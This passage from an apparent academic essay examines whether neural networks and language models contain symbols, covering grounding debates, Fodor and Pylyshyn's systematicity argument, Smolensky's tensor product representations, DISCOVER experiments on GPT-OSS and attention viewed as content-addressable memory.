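A probe may detect a different feature that correlates with the intended one. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original statements. Similarly, a probe for grammatical number could turn out to detect a final *s*. Testing it on *lens* and *children* would show whether it did.

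### Representations that are not symbols

Even if the plural value passes all these tests, it might not be a symbol, because many things represent without being symbols. A city map, for example, represents distances in the city through distances on the paper. Those distances on the paper are not free to stand for something else, since moving the school on the map changes its relation to every street around it.

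The height of the mercury in a thermometer is an analogue magnitude, a quantity that represents another by its size. It has the function of representing temperature and can misrepresent it, but it lacks the reusable parts of a symbol. If a network represented its certainty by how far a vector extended along some direction, that would also be an analogue magnitude.

In a similarity space, such as the space of colours, what a point represents depends on its position relative to the other points. Orange lies between red and yellow, and a system can use that position to predict how people will describe the colour. The colour experiment is evidence that the model has a structure of this kind, but it does not show that the model has a token for *orange* that it can move into a new structure without the neighbouring colours.

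Othello-GPT's board states look more like symbols, since each square has one of three discrete contents and these can combine in a huge number of ways. But a probe can succeed on every square even if "mine" at C3 and "mine" at D5 are unrelated patterns. For the two to be tokens of one type, some later process would have to treat them as the same pattern. The same question arises for the plural value. In *the dogs chase the cat*, it has to be positive for "dogs" and negative for "cat", and something has to keep track of which value belongs to which noun. A value that is always in the same place and always leads to the same choice of verb would represent number, but it could not be part of a structure that assigns a number to each noun.

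### Designation and content

Newell's notion of designation, which requires only that a process's behavior depend on an object, differs from content in the philosophers' sense. The difference is clearest in cases of error. If a faulty program puts a recipe at address 10, where *cats chase dogs* should be, the address now designates the recipe. This is not a misrepresentation, because an address gives access to whatever is stored there.

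Records are harder for Newell's formula to handle because they can be false. Suppose that in the earlier camera example a fox crosses the yard, the first program writes *dogs* in cell 14, and the second program therefore locks the gate. The gate would have stayed open if no fox had come, so by Newell's formula the record arguably designates the fox. A philosopher would normally say that the record means dogs and is false. Newell's formula doesn't specify what the record was supposed to depend on, whereas accounts like Millikan's use functions to specify this.

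Content can also concern things that do not exist. People can think about unicorns, although nothing they do depends on a unicorn. A token of *unicorn* in a list-processing program can give access to a list of facts about horns and horses, but there is no unicorn for it to designate. Conversely, the name PRINT designates a process the machine can run but is neither true nor false.

The plural value plausibly meets Newell's condition. It designates the noun's number relative to the process that scores the verbs, because replacing *dogs* with *dog* changes the verb, and a value taken from a different noun would make the verb agree with that noun. It works like the record in cell 14 rather than the address in cell 62, because the later blocks use it without consulting the noun again. An account of designation can therefore be given before philosophers agree on content. It has to identify a process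 and show what that process depends on, which is close to what Yetman and Harding ask for under the heading of use.

### Harnad and Touretzky on grounding

Grammatical number is in the text that a network reads, but dogs are not, so grounding becomes a problem for representations of dogs. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unknown marks with others, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic machine was in this position, and that its symbols had only the meaning that the people using it gave them.

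His solution was to ground symbols in two kinds of non-symbolic representation. Iconic representations are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses project onto the retina, and an animal can compare them to tell two horses apart. But these shapes are too numerous, and blend into one another too much, for the animal to recognise something as a horse from them alone. To do that, it also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them. The name *horse* can then be attached to this categorical representation. Once *horse* and *stripes* are grounded, *zebra* can get its meaning from the description "horse with stripes".

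Harnad suggested that neural networks learn the detectors that ground symbols. Network states are therefore essential in his scheme, but they are not themselves symbols. He held that networks did not combine and recombine their patterns according to a systematic syntax, and that nothing can be symbolic outside a system that does. On this view, a detector's output is part of "an inert taxonomy" until it can enter into propositions. Harnad was writing in 1990 about networks far simpler than transformers, so his judgement about networks would need checking again, but the distinction between grounding a symbol and being one does not depend on it.

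Touretzky replied in 1993 that grounding is irrelevant to what symbols are. Researchers had worked for decades on how to represent a sentence such as *What if the dog had wanted to chase a red ball?*, and he saw no sign that the lack of a connection between a camera and the words *dog*, *red* and *ball* had held them back. The difficulties concerned structure, such as how to represent a dog's wishes or something that did not happen. He thought classical AI programs were limited because they used the wrong kind of symbols, and that attaching sensors would not change this. He added that building a good horse detector amounts to building a vision system, which a person could do without learning anything about symbols.

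Touretzky allowed that a system without senses might lack something. If a pen-pal is really a sealed symbol processor and someone asks it to describe the view from its window, any description it gives will be made up. Such a system may also have trouble with mental images and spatial metaphors, and so may not think as people do. But if a system without senses had those abilities, he would have called it a far better symbol processor than anything cognitive science had built.

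Touretzky is right that grounding doesn't turn a detector into a symbol. ALVINN's camera causally linked the network's hidden units to real roads but didn't give them the ability to combine. Grounding does affect what a symbol can designate. Without a camera, address 10 still designated a list, but nothing in the machine designated an animal.

### What makes a physical state syntactic

Harnad and Touretzky both assume that it is clear when a machine has tokens to be grounded. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, distinguishes the question of how a token gets its meaning from the question of how a lump of matter comes to be a token. John Searle had argued in the early 1990s that matter becomes a token only because someone treats it as one. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, and a symbol's type depends on its form, but according to Searle a physical thing has such a form only relative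 to an observer who assigns it. Anyone can count the open doors on a street as 1s and the closed doors as 0s, and then read the street as a string of digits. If the same is true of brains and computers, nobody could discover that a system contains symbols.

Thompson's counterexample is the genetic code. In DNA, groups of three chemical bases specify the amino acids from which a cell makes proteins. AAG, for example, specifies lysine in nearly all living things. The code is digital because a group either is AAG or is not, regardless of small physical variations. It is arbitrary because another assignment would apparently have worked just as well, and the groups can follow one another in countless orders. No observer set up the code. Thompson adopts the biologist Howard Pattee's test, under which a system has its own internal language if it writes and reads its own messages. Cells do this when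 they copy DNA and build proteins from it.

The street of doors fails Pattee's test because nothing in the street reads the doors. A transformer comes closer to passing, because its blocks add vectors to the residual stream and later blocks take their input from it, so the network both writes and reads the patterns there. If later blocks respond to every sufficiently positive plural value in the same way, "plural" is a type for the network, and researchers can discover it. Searle's complaint is fair if the grouping exists only in a probe.

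Thompson did not think his example of the genetic code supported the traditional theory of the mind as a symbol processor. The code works only inside the chemistry of a living cell, which it also helps to maintain, so it isn't like software that can be moved from one machine to another. A direction in a network is similarly tied to its surroundings, since the same numbers would usually have no comparable effect in a different network.

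### Whether a language model's vectors refer

A language model that has read only text seems to be in the position of Harnad's learner, with vectors in place of Chinese characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models can escape it. They first separate five things that people mean by grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
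|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | other words, such as *pet* and *furry* |
| Communicative | what another speaker means by *dogs* |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Every kind of grounding except referential grounding connects one representation to another, which leaves open how any representation connects to the world. The same is true of Harnad's own solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. Its representation of the word *football* would be richly connected to kicks and cheers, but the network would still have learned only from recordings. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

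A matching structure is not sufficient for reference either, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. Studies have found that language models' vectors for places partly reflect the places' coordinates, and that their vectors for colours partly match the relations between real colours. Such a match can contribute to reference only when combined with causal information and a history of learning or selection, the two factors that most theories of content rely on.

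Language models have the causal link indirectly, through text. People write about dogs partly because of what dogs do, so their texts carry information about dogs, and training passes some of it on to the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from other people, who may have learned about it the same way.

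It is harder to show that a language model has the right kind of history, because predicting the next word succeeds or fails according to the text, whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Because these people are told to prefer truthful answers, success at this stage depends on what the world is like. The model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. They think a prompt with worked examples can set a temporary standard of the same kind, even for models without this training.

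People can only reward what they believe to be true, though. If they share a false belief about dogs, training will favour answers that repeat it, so one could equally say that the model's function is to produce statements that people accept. The argument also doesn't identify which internal vector, if any, has the function of carrying information about dogs, because it gives a function involving the world only to the model's whole answers. Researchers would need evidence of the kind that Harding and Yetman describe to identify such a vector.

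Other critics object to the notion of grounding itself. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether referential grounding deserves priority over the other kinds, and asks what it achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open whether it is such evidence. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Cojocariu holds that the problem remains unsolved because organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them. On that view, no amount of feedback on text would be enough. Newell and Simon's definition requires less, since a system can designate an object that does not matter to it.

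Coelho Mollo and Millière describe language models as systems that compute over vectors rather than symbols, and they consider this compatible with the claim that the vectors refer. If they are right, a vector could refer to dogs just as the word *dogs* does, but lack the word's ability to form part of a sentence such as *cats chase dogs*.

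## Constituent structure in vectors

The word *dogs* is part of the sentence *cats chase dogs*, and a writer can take it out and put it into another sentence. A vector that encodes the sentence also has parts, but these are numbers, and usually none of them stands for dogs. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a network with only such parts could not explain thought. They argued that a network with parts that worked like words could explain it, but would just be one way of implementing a symbol system.

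### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argues against connectionists, the researchers who use neural networks to model the mind. It begins by observing that anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller who has memorised phrases from a phrase book might be able to say only one of the two. People do learn vocabulary piecemeal, and can know the word *cat* without knowing the phrase *deciduous conifer*, but they don't learn the sentences of their language that way.

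Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and held that thought has it too. They were even prepared to bet that it extends to animals without language. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

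1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only good explanation is that the two mental representations have the same parts in different arrangements.
3. The representations in a connectionist network do not have parts of this kind.
4. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of its representations.

The parts of a symbolic expression are called its constituents. When a symbol system stores the expression *A and B*, it also stores a token of *A*, because the longer expression physically contains the shorter one. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the structure of symbols corresponds to physical structure in the brain or machine, and they thought this was why Newell spoke of *physical* symbol systems. They added that this physical structure must also cause the system's behaviour, so a machine would not count as a physical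 symbol system if it contained structured expressions but their structure had no effect on what it did.

A connectionist could try to avoid constituents by giving the network a separate feature for each word in each role, such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "John as agent" and "John as patient" would then have nothing in common except the labels researchers give them. Nothing would explain why a mind with one of these features always has the other. The features also cannot distinguish some longer thoughts. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the same features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because "Mary as patient" does not record whether Mary is loved or hated. Richer features could record this, but the network would need about as many of them as there are sentences.

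In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin states the resulting challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's design. If it explains systematicity by implementing a system of structured symbols, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement such a system, since one can build a Turing machine out of simple units.

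A network that implements a symbol system contains symbols, even if it is no rival to the symbolic theory. So if the dilemma is sound, any network with systematic abilities must contain symbols. But the argument assumes that nothing else explains systematicity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn said only that no other explanation seemed to be available.

### Fillers, roles and products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for a network to encode structure without storing each constituent separately. Each unit multiplies one feature of a role by one feature of its filler. When there are several role-filler pairs, each unit adds up its products across the pairs. The code for the whole structure is called a tensor product representation.

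Suppose, for example, that the vector for *cats* is (1, 1) and the vector for *dogs* is (1, −1). The role of subject has the vector (1, 1), and the role of object has (1, −1). A filler and a role can have the same vector because the network uses them differently. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The four products form a grid with two rows and two columns. The filler's first number gives the top row, and its second gives the bottom row. The calculations for the two sentences, without the verb, are as follows.

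| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cats* as subject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *dogs* as object | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum: *cats chase dogs*** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *dogs* as subject | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| *cats* as object | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Sum: *dogs chase cats*** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two sentences have different codes, whereas adding the word vectors alone would give them the same one. The network can also recover the fillers, a step called unbinding. To find the subject of *cats chase dogs*, it multiplies each row of the grid, entry by entry, by half the subject vector, (0.5, 0.5), and adds up the products in that row. The top row gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The result is (1, 1), the vector for *cats*. The same calculation on the other sentence gives (1, −1), the vector for *dogs*.

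Unbinding is exact here because multiplying the matching entries of the subject and object role vectors and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0. The object's filler therefore contributes nothing when the network unbinds the subject. With only two numbers per role, a third role cannot be independent of these two. Suppose *chase* and the role of verb both have the vector (1, 0). Adding this pair changes the top left number from 2 to 3, and unbinding the subject now gives (1.5, 1). This is still closer to *cats* than to *dogs* or *chase*, so a later step could correct it. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even when the role vectors are not fully independent.

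Tensor products also avoid the problem with features like "John as agent". The network makes "*cats* as subject" and "*cats* as object" from the same filler vector, so they share more than a label. If the network acquires a new vector, say (0, 1) for *mice*, it can bind it to either role in the same way, without learning a separate code for mice as subjects.

If a network simply added up the pairs for two clauses, the sum would not show which subject went with which object. The network can avoid this by using products for the roles as well, so that "subject of the first clause" combines a vector for *subject* with a vector for *first clause*. In the example, the grid would then need eight numbers instead of four, and every further level of nesting would double it again. In a list-processing program, by contrast, a nested list takes up only a few more cells. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that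 networks cannot have an expandable memory, since adding units changes the machine itself. A network of fixed size can represent nesting exactly with tensor products only to a fixed depth, so it does not meet Newell and Simon's requirement that the design itself set no limit.

### Whether the parts of a sum are present

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected Smolensky's solution. They held that a classical constituent must be present as a token whenever the whole expression is. In the earlier example of a list in memory, a cell holds *cats* whenever the machine stores *cats chase dogs*. But in the tensor product example, "*cats* as subject" is a grid of four 1s, and the grid for the sentence contains no 1s. Only the sum exists in the network. Someone can work out which pairs were added to produce it, but Fodor and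 McLaughlin held that constituents that are not actually there cannot cause anything.

In the same year, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality that help clarify the disagreement. A scheme has concatenative compositionality if each complex expression contains tokens of its constituents, as written sentences do. It has functional compositionality if general and reliable processes can build an expression from its constituents and recover them from it. Every concatenative scheme that a machine can use is also functional, but a functional scheme need not be concatenative.

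A number code illustrates the difference. If *cats* is 1 and *dogs* is 3, a sentence can be encoded as 2 to the power of the subject's number times 3 to the power of the object's number. *Cats chase dogs* becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and *dogs chase cats* becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Counting how many times the result divides evenly by 2 recovers the subject, yet neither 54 nor 24 contains a token of 1 or 3. Like this code, tensor products are functional but not concatenative. Fodor and McLaughlin thought only concatenative structure could explain systematicity.

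Smolensky's general view of networks, set out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), suggests a reply. He called the activities of individual units "subsymbols". A network typically uses many subsymbols in place of one symbol in a traditional theory, and many small numerical operations in place of one discrete operation, such as fetching an item from memory. The exact causal account therefore describes the units, and the description in terms of symbols is a higher-level approximation. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, used this separation of levels to argue that networks can account for systematicity without implementing a classical system. Fodor, however, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees, the branching diagrams of a sentence's structure, and maintained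 that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

The example gives some reason to side with Smolensky on causation. Suppose a later part of the network finds the subject by the calculation above. If *mice* replaces *dogs* as the object, every number in the grid changes, from 2, 0, 0, 2 to 1, 1, 2, 0, but the calculation still gives (1, 1), the vector for *cats*. If *dogs* replaces *cats* as the subject, the result changes. This part of the network therefore depends on the subject but not the object, even though no unit belongs to either one. Similarly, the waves from every radio station add up to a single voltage in an aerial, yet a receiver tuned to one station responds only to that station, and it would be odd to deny that the station's signal is in the aerial.

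However, the sum does not determine its constituents. The network would also get the grid 2, 0, 0, 2 by binding (2, 0) to a role with the vector (1, 0), and (0, 2) to a role with the vector (0, 1), so a researcher could not tell from the grid alone which pairs were in it. *Cats* and *dogs* are the constituents because later parts of the network unbind the grid with the subject and object vectors. If nothing in the network did so, the pairs would exist only in the researcher's description, and Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint would be correct. This fits Newell's view that a pattern designates something only relative to a process. Newell and Simon did not say whether addition could be one of the physical relations that join tokens into an expression.

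Fodor and McLaughlin also demanded that systematicity follow necessarily from a network's design. Tensor products do not meet this demand, because a designer can just as easily build a network without them. But symbol systems do not seem to meet it either. Nothing in a machine's design would prevent a programmer from writing a list-processing program that accepts *cats chase dogs* and rejects *dogs chase cats*. In both cases, something else, such as evolution, learning or the programmer's intentions, has to explain why the system uses its structure systematically.

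By 1994 researchers had proposed many models as answers to the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether any of them met it. Most of this debate concerned what networks could do in principle. It left open whether a network would learn to use tensor products through training if nobody had designed it to use them.

### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

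McCoy and colleagues, one of whom is Smolensky, describe three positions on how networks and symbols are related. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks allows us to remove symbols from theories of cognition. On this view, symbolic theories may roughly describe some behaviour, but they misdescribe the processes that produce it. Implementationalists, of whom Fodor and Pylyshyn are the best known, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivists, following Smolensky, hold that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit this is, but it could be unlimited training, size or numerical precision, or the absence of noise.

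Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed with implementationalists that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but argued that it is still relevant to psychology. Their example is a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from one of them and adding 1 to the other. It always gets the right answer, but it needs a million steps to add a million to a million, and most people can do that sum in less than a second. If neurons are slow enough to allow only about a hundred steps in that time, no brain uses this procedure. The implementation therefore limits which symbolic theories can be true of a mind. It also affects the mistakes a system makes after damage. When similar things have similar codes, a damaged code may still lead to a related item, which is a more human mistake than retrieving nothing or something random.

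An eliminativist would expect a symbolic description of a trained network's vectors to fit poorly, or to have little to do with how the network behaves. An implementationalist would expect the vectors to implement an exact symbol system, apart from any noise in the medium. A limitivist would expect a symbolic description to fit closely but imperfectly, and to matter to the network's behaviour.

### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

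McCoy and colleagues test these predictions with a method called DISCOVER. They start with a trained network, the target, and build a second model whose output is always a tensor product representation. The second model computes

E = W(Σ f(i) ⊗ r(i)) + b,

where f(i) and r(i) are the vectors for the filler and role in each pair, and ⊗ stands for the multiplication in the example above. The sum runs over all the pairs. The matrix W and the vector b then stretch, rotate and shift the result so that it can match the target's own vectors. The researchers decide which items count as fillers and which positions count as roles. Training finds the numbers in f, r, W and b that make E as close as possible to the target's vector for the same input.

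The researchers test E by putting it into the target in place of the target's own vector and checking whether the target still gives the right answer, because a close numerical fit alone is not enough. They call the proportion of right answers the approximation accuracy.

They first trained a small network to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector, so the vector must record both the letters and their order. The researchers tried several definitions of a letter's role: its position counted from the left, its position counted from the right, both positions together ("bidirectional" roles), its neighbours, and, as a control, a single role shared by all positions. With bidirectional roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% in each of ten trained copies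 of the network. Accuracy was nearly as high with roles counted from the right, which makes sense because a reversed list begins with the last letter, but it was poor with roles counted from the left.

The failures show that DISCOVER can't fit every network with every set of roles. For instance, if a code is a tensor product with roles numbered from the left, then subtracting the vector for Q S from the vector for Q M Z and adding the vector for V S must give the vector for V M Z. Many possible codes would not obey this equation. Having more roles didn't guarantee a better result either, since the bidirectional set, with only 21 roles, did better than the set based on neighbouring letters, which had 729.

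McCoy and colleagues got similar results with several kinds of network, including transformers, and with additional tasks that involved copying a list or alternating between its two ends. The average accuracy with bidirectional roles was above 99% in every case but one, which was 97.3%. When they trained networks to put letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the control that gave every letter the same role also fit well. The networks seem to have encoded order only when the task required it.

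### Seven language models

A transformer has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop to represent it. By that point the model has processed the entire sentence, and earlier work suggested that information about sentences collects there. They studied seven open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

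For each model, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vector at the full stop. It perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*. It usually reproduced more than 85% of short lists of nouns and more than half of the more complex sentences, even though a single wrong word counted as a failure. The researchers then replaced the language models' vectors with tensor products fitted by DISCOVER. With suitable roles, the network did about as well on lists and remained perfect on simple sentences.

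On complex sentences, it did better with the tensor products than with the real vectors. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, exact reconstructions rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that DISCOVER produces a clean one. The roles that worked best here numbered the words from both ends of the sentence. Roles based on grammar, such as "adjective of the object", did considerably worse, so the vectors at the full stop seem to record mainly word order.

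These experiments show that the structure is present in the vectors, but not that the language models use it, since a separately trained network read it from the vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding experiment on GPT-OSS, a model released by OpenAI, using six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The tasks include evaluating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, giving the conclusion of a syllogism, and putting a sentence into the passive. GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly and at least 94% of the problems in every other task.

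They fitted tensor products to the vectors at every input position in all 25 layers, except for the instructions and other wording that was the same in every problem. They then replaced the model's own vectors with these products and let it write its answer. The best set of roles was specific to each task and based on the assumption that each vector encodes its own token together with all the tokens before it. In a language task, for example, one role was "subject noun, as encoded at the object's adjective". With these roles, the model answered almost as accurately as with its own vectors, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

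This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because a vector may contain much more than the probe detects. Here the researchers replaced the whole vector, so whatever the tensor products left out made little difference to these tasks.

### Editing one pair

Replacing a whole vector does not show whether the network responds to individual constituents. In a tensor product, a researcher can change a single constituent by subtracting one role-filler pair and adding another. In the earlier example, subtracting "*dogs* as object" from the grid for *cats chase dogs* and adding "*mice* as object" gives exactly the grid for *cats chase mice*. If GPT-OSS uses such a code, the same edit to its vectors should make it behave as if the sentence had changed.

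McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks. On average, the model gave the answer that matched the edited input 90.3% of the time. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem worked 97.8% of the time. For example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

Other edits kept the filler but changed its role. The researchers could edit the vectors for *The economists stopped the polite tourists* to move *polite* from the object to the subject, and the model would continue as if the economists were the polite ones. Moving an adjective succeeded 98% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. The model also changed a verb from singular to plural when a moved clause required it. Edits that respected word order but ignored grammatical structure had low success rates, so GPT-OSS was using more than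 word order in these tasks, in contrast to the result for the vectors at the full stop.

A word's own position seems to hold most of the information about which word is present. When the researchers edited only that position, changing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role succeeded much less often. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over many positions.

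These edits are evidence that a bound pair meets several of Newell and Simon's conditions. The pattern for *polite* contributes to many larger structures, and later computation depends on both the word and its role. But Newell and Simon also required the system to be able to modify its own expressions, and here the researchers made the edits. The edits show that GPT-OSS can use a rearranged structure, but not that it can do the rearranging itself whenever a task calls for it.

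### New pairings

A network could pass all these tests even if it used the kind of code that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, with a separate pattern for each word in each role and no systematic relation between "*cats* as subject" and "*cats* as object". DISCOVER could then learn every pattern individually, and the replacements and edits would still work.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues refitted DISCOVER with certain pairs withheld, then tested it on lists that contained them. In the letter experiments, for instance, no training list had C in third position. If the target builds every pair from a shared filler vector and a shared role vector, DISCOVER can derive the withheld pairs from the others. It has no basis for doing so if each pair has its own unrelated pattern.

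The researchers compared the results with the best possible guessing. If a list of six letters contains three withheld pairings, DISCOVER's vector at best lets the target place the other three letters correctly, which leaves three letters for three empty places. These can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, only one of which is correct. With *n* withheld pairings, the chance of success is therefore 1/*n*!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so for four pairings it is 1 in 24.

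DISCOVER did much better than this baseline in most cases. Among the networks trained on letters, the only exception was a transformer on the task that alternates between the two ends of a list. DISCOVER also clearly beat the baseline for the vectors at the full stop in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS in every task except arithmetic.

In the other experiments on arithmetic, tensor products could replace the model's vectors with only a small loss, and edits to individual numbers nearly always worked. Without the test on withheld pairings, arithmetic would have looked like a clear case of systematic binding. GPT-OSS may instead use a separate pattern for each number in each position. An arithmetic problem has only three places for a whole number from −9 to 9, so this would require few patterns. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise could also explain a failure to beat the baseline,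 so the result does not show that systematic binding is absent.

This test examines how the language model encodes combinations, not how well it handles new ones. The researchers withheld pairings from DISCOVER, but GPT-OSS's training data probably included most of them. Networks often do poorly on combinations that were absent from their training data. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen reported in 2020 that networks trained with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

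McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with an older system that stored a separate vector for every word in a table. The vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, was roughly the vector for *queen*, but only because training had shaped the vector for *queen*. If the word had been missing from the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. Such a network would have systematic representations but could not freely form new ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably say that this leaves out the most important part of systematicity, which is that understanding one sentence enables someone to understand a related one. The network would also fail to meet Newell and Simon's requirement that a system be able to create any expression.

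### Approximate symbols

The method has other limits. The researchers supplied the roles, so a good fit shows that their roles are sufficient but not that the network uses exactly those. A network that only numbered positions from the left would also fit the bidirectional roles, because these include the position from the left. Other schemes that bind by multiplying and combine by adding would also fit, since they are special cases of the formula. The tasks were narrow, and a short symbolic program could solve any of them perfectly. DISCOVER also does not explain how a network computes these vectors or how later layers use them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. Transformers usually have no component that calculates tensor products, although attention may have a similar effect.

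They conclude in favour of limitivism. The edits succeeded far too often for the structure to be irrelevant, which counts against eliminativism. But a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, and GPT-OSS did so only about nine times in ten. They also cite the network that reconstructed complex sentences from the vectors at the full stop. It had trained only on the real vectors but did better with clean tensor products, as one would expect if the real vectors have a nearly symbolic structure.

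An eliminativist could answer that the experiments use the cases most favourable to symbols. Arithmetic and logic have exact rules, and the researchers used a small grammar to write their language problems. A symbolic description might fit the model's behaviour there but fail on ordinary conversation, where much depends on context and degree. McCoy and colleagues accept that their results do not cover such cases. But this answer would considerably weaken a common eliminativist argument, which cites the success of networks in language and mathematics as evidence that these domains do not require symbols.

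An implementationalist could question whether the missing ten per cent is due to GPT-OSS. If the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, or if DISCOVER learned slightly wrong vectors, some edits would fail even in a perfect symbol system. Real errors in the network need not count against implementation either. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a symbolic theory can attribute irregular behaviour to the physical medium that realises the symbols. A computer's voltages are noisy too, but we don't conclude from this that its symbols are only approximate. The improvement from 71% to 96% seems to favour this view, since removing the deviations from the tensor product made the vectors easier to read.

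That reply works only if the deviations are noise. McCoy and colleagues think they may be useful, perhaps by letting a network combine exact structure with the statistical properties of language. The reconstruction experiment can't settle this, because the network only had to reproduce the words of the sentence, and any other information in the vector would have interfered. A better test would replace a language model's vectors with exact tensor products while it predicts ordinary text. If its predictions became worse, even with well-chosen roles, then the deviations would be contributing something to prediction that the symbolic description leaves out.

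## Variables, pointers and procedures in transformers

The address 10 in the list-processing example leads to a structure stored elsewhere, and PRINT designates a procedure. A vector can encode every word of *cats chase dogs* without doing either. To meet the rest of Newell and Simon's definition, a transformer would need something comparable to both, and attention is the obvious place to look for it.

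### Attention as addressing

Suppose a prompt says *Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam* and then asks what Joe loves. Suppose also that earlier blocks have copied each name to the position of the food after it, so the vector at *jam* contains information about Joe. An attention head, which is one of the attention calculations that a transformer runs side by side, might then compute these keys and values:

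| Position | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *pie* | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| *jam* | (0, 1) | (0, 5) |

At the end of the question, the head computes the query (0, 4), because the question is about Joe. The dot products of this query with the two keys are 0 and 4. Dividing by √2 gives 0 and about 2.8, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.06 and 0.94. If we ignore the other positions, the head adds 0.06 × (5, 0) + 0.94 × (0, 5), or about (0.3, 4.7), to the vector at the end of the question. This is close to the value for *jam*, so later blocks can raise the score of *jam* as the answer.

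The outcome is much like that of following an address, but the steps are different.

| Step | Following the address 10 | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | the number 10 | a query computed from the vector at the current position |
| Selection | the hardware goes straight to cell 10 | the head compares the query with the key at every available position |
| What comes back | the exact content of one cell | a weighted sum of the values at all those positions |
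| If nothing suitable is there | whatever happens to be in cell 10 | still a blend, since the weights always sum to one |
| What happens next | a process can put the result in any cell | the head adds the result to the vector at the current position |

An address selects a memory cell by its location, but a query selects a position by what its key contains. If Joe's clause came first, the same query would still find *jam*. Computer scientists call this content-addressable memory, and human memory seems to work in a similar way. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (Van Gils, Sommers and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a model of symbols in the brain, includes the ability to retrieve a whole memory from a part of it among the things a theory of cognition must explain. Newell and Simon required symbols to give access to things, but not necessarily by location, so matching by content does not rule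 out symbols.

Blending is a bigger departure, but a network can make it as small as necessary. If the query were (0, 8) instead of (0, 4), the weights would be about 0.003 and 0.997. The remaining contribution from *pie* would matter only if it affected later computation.

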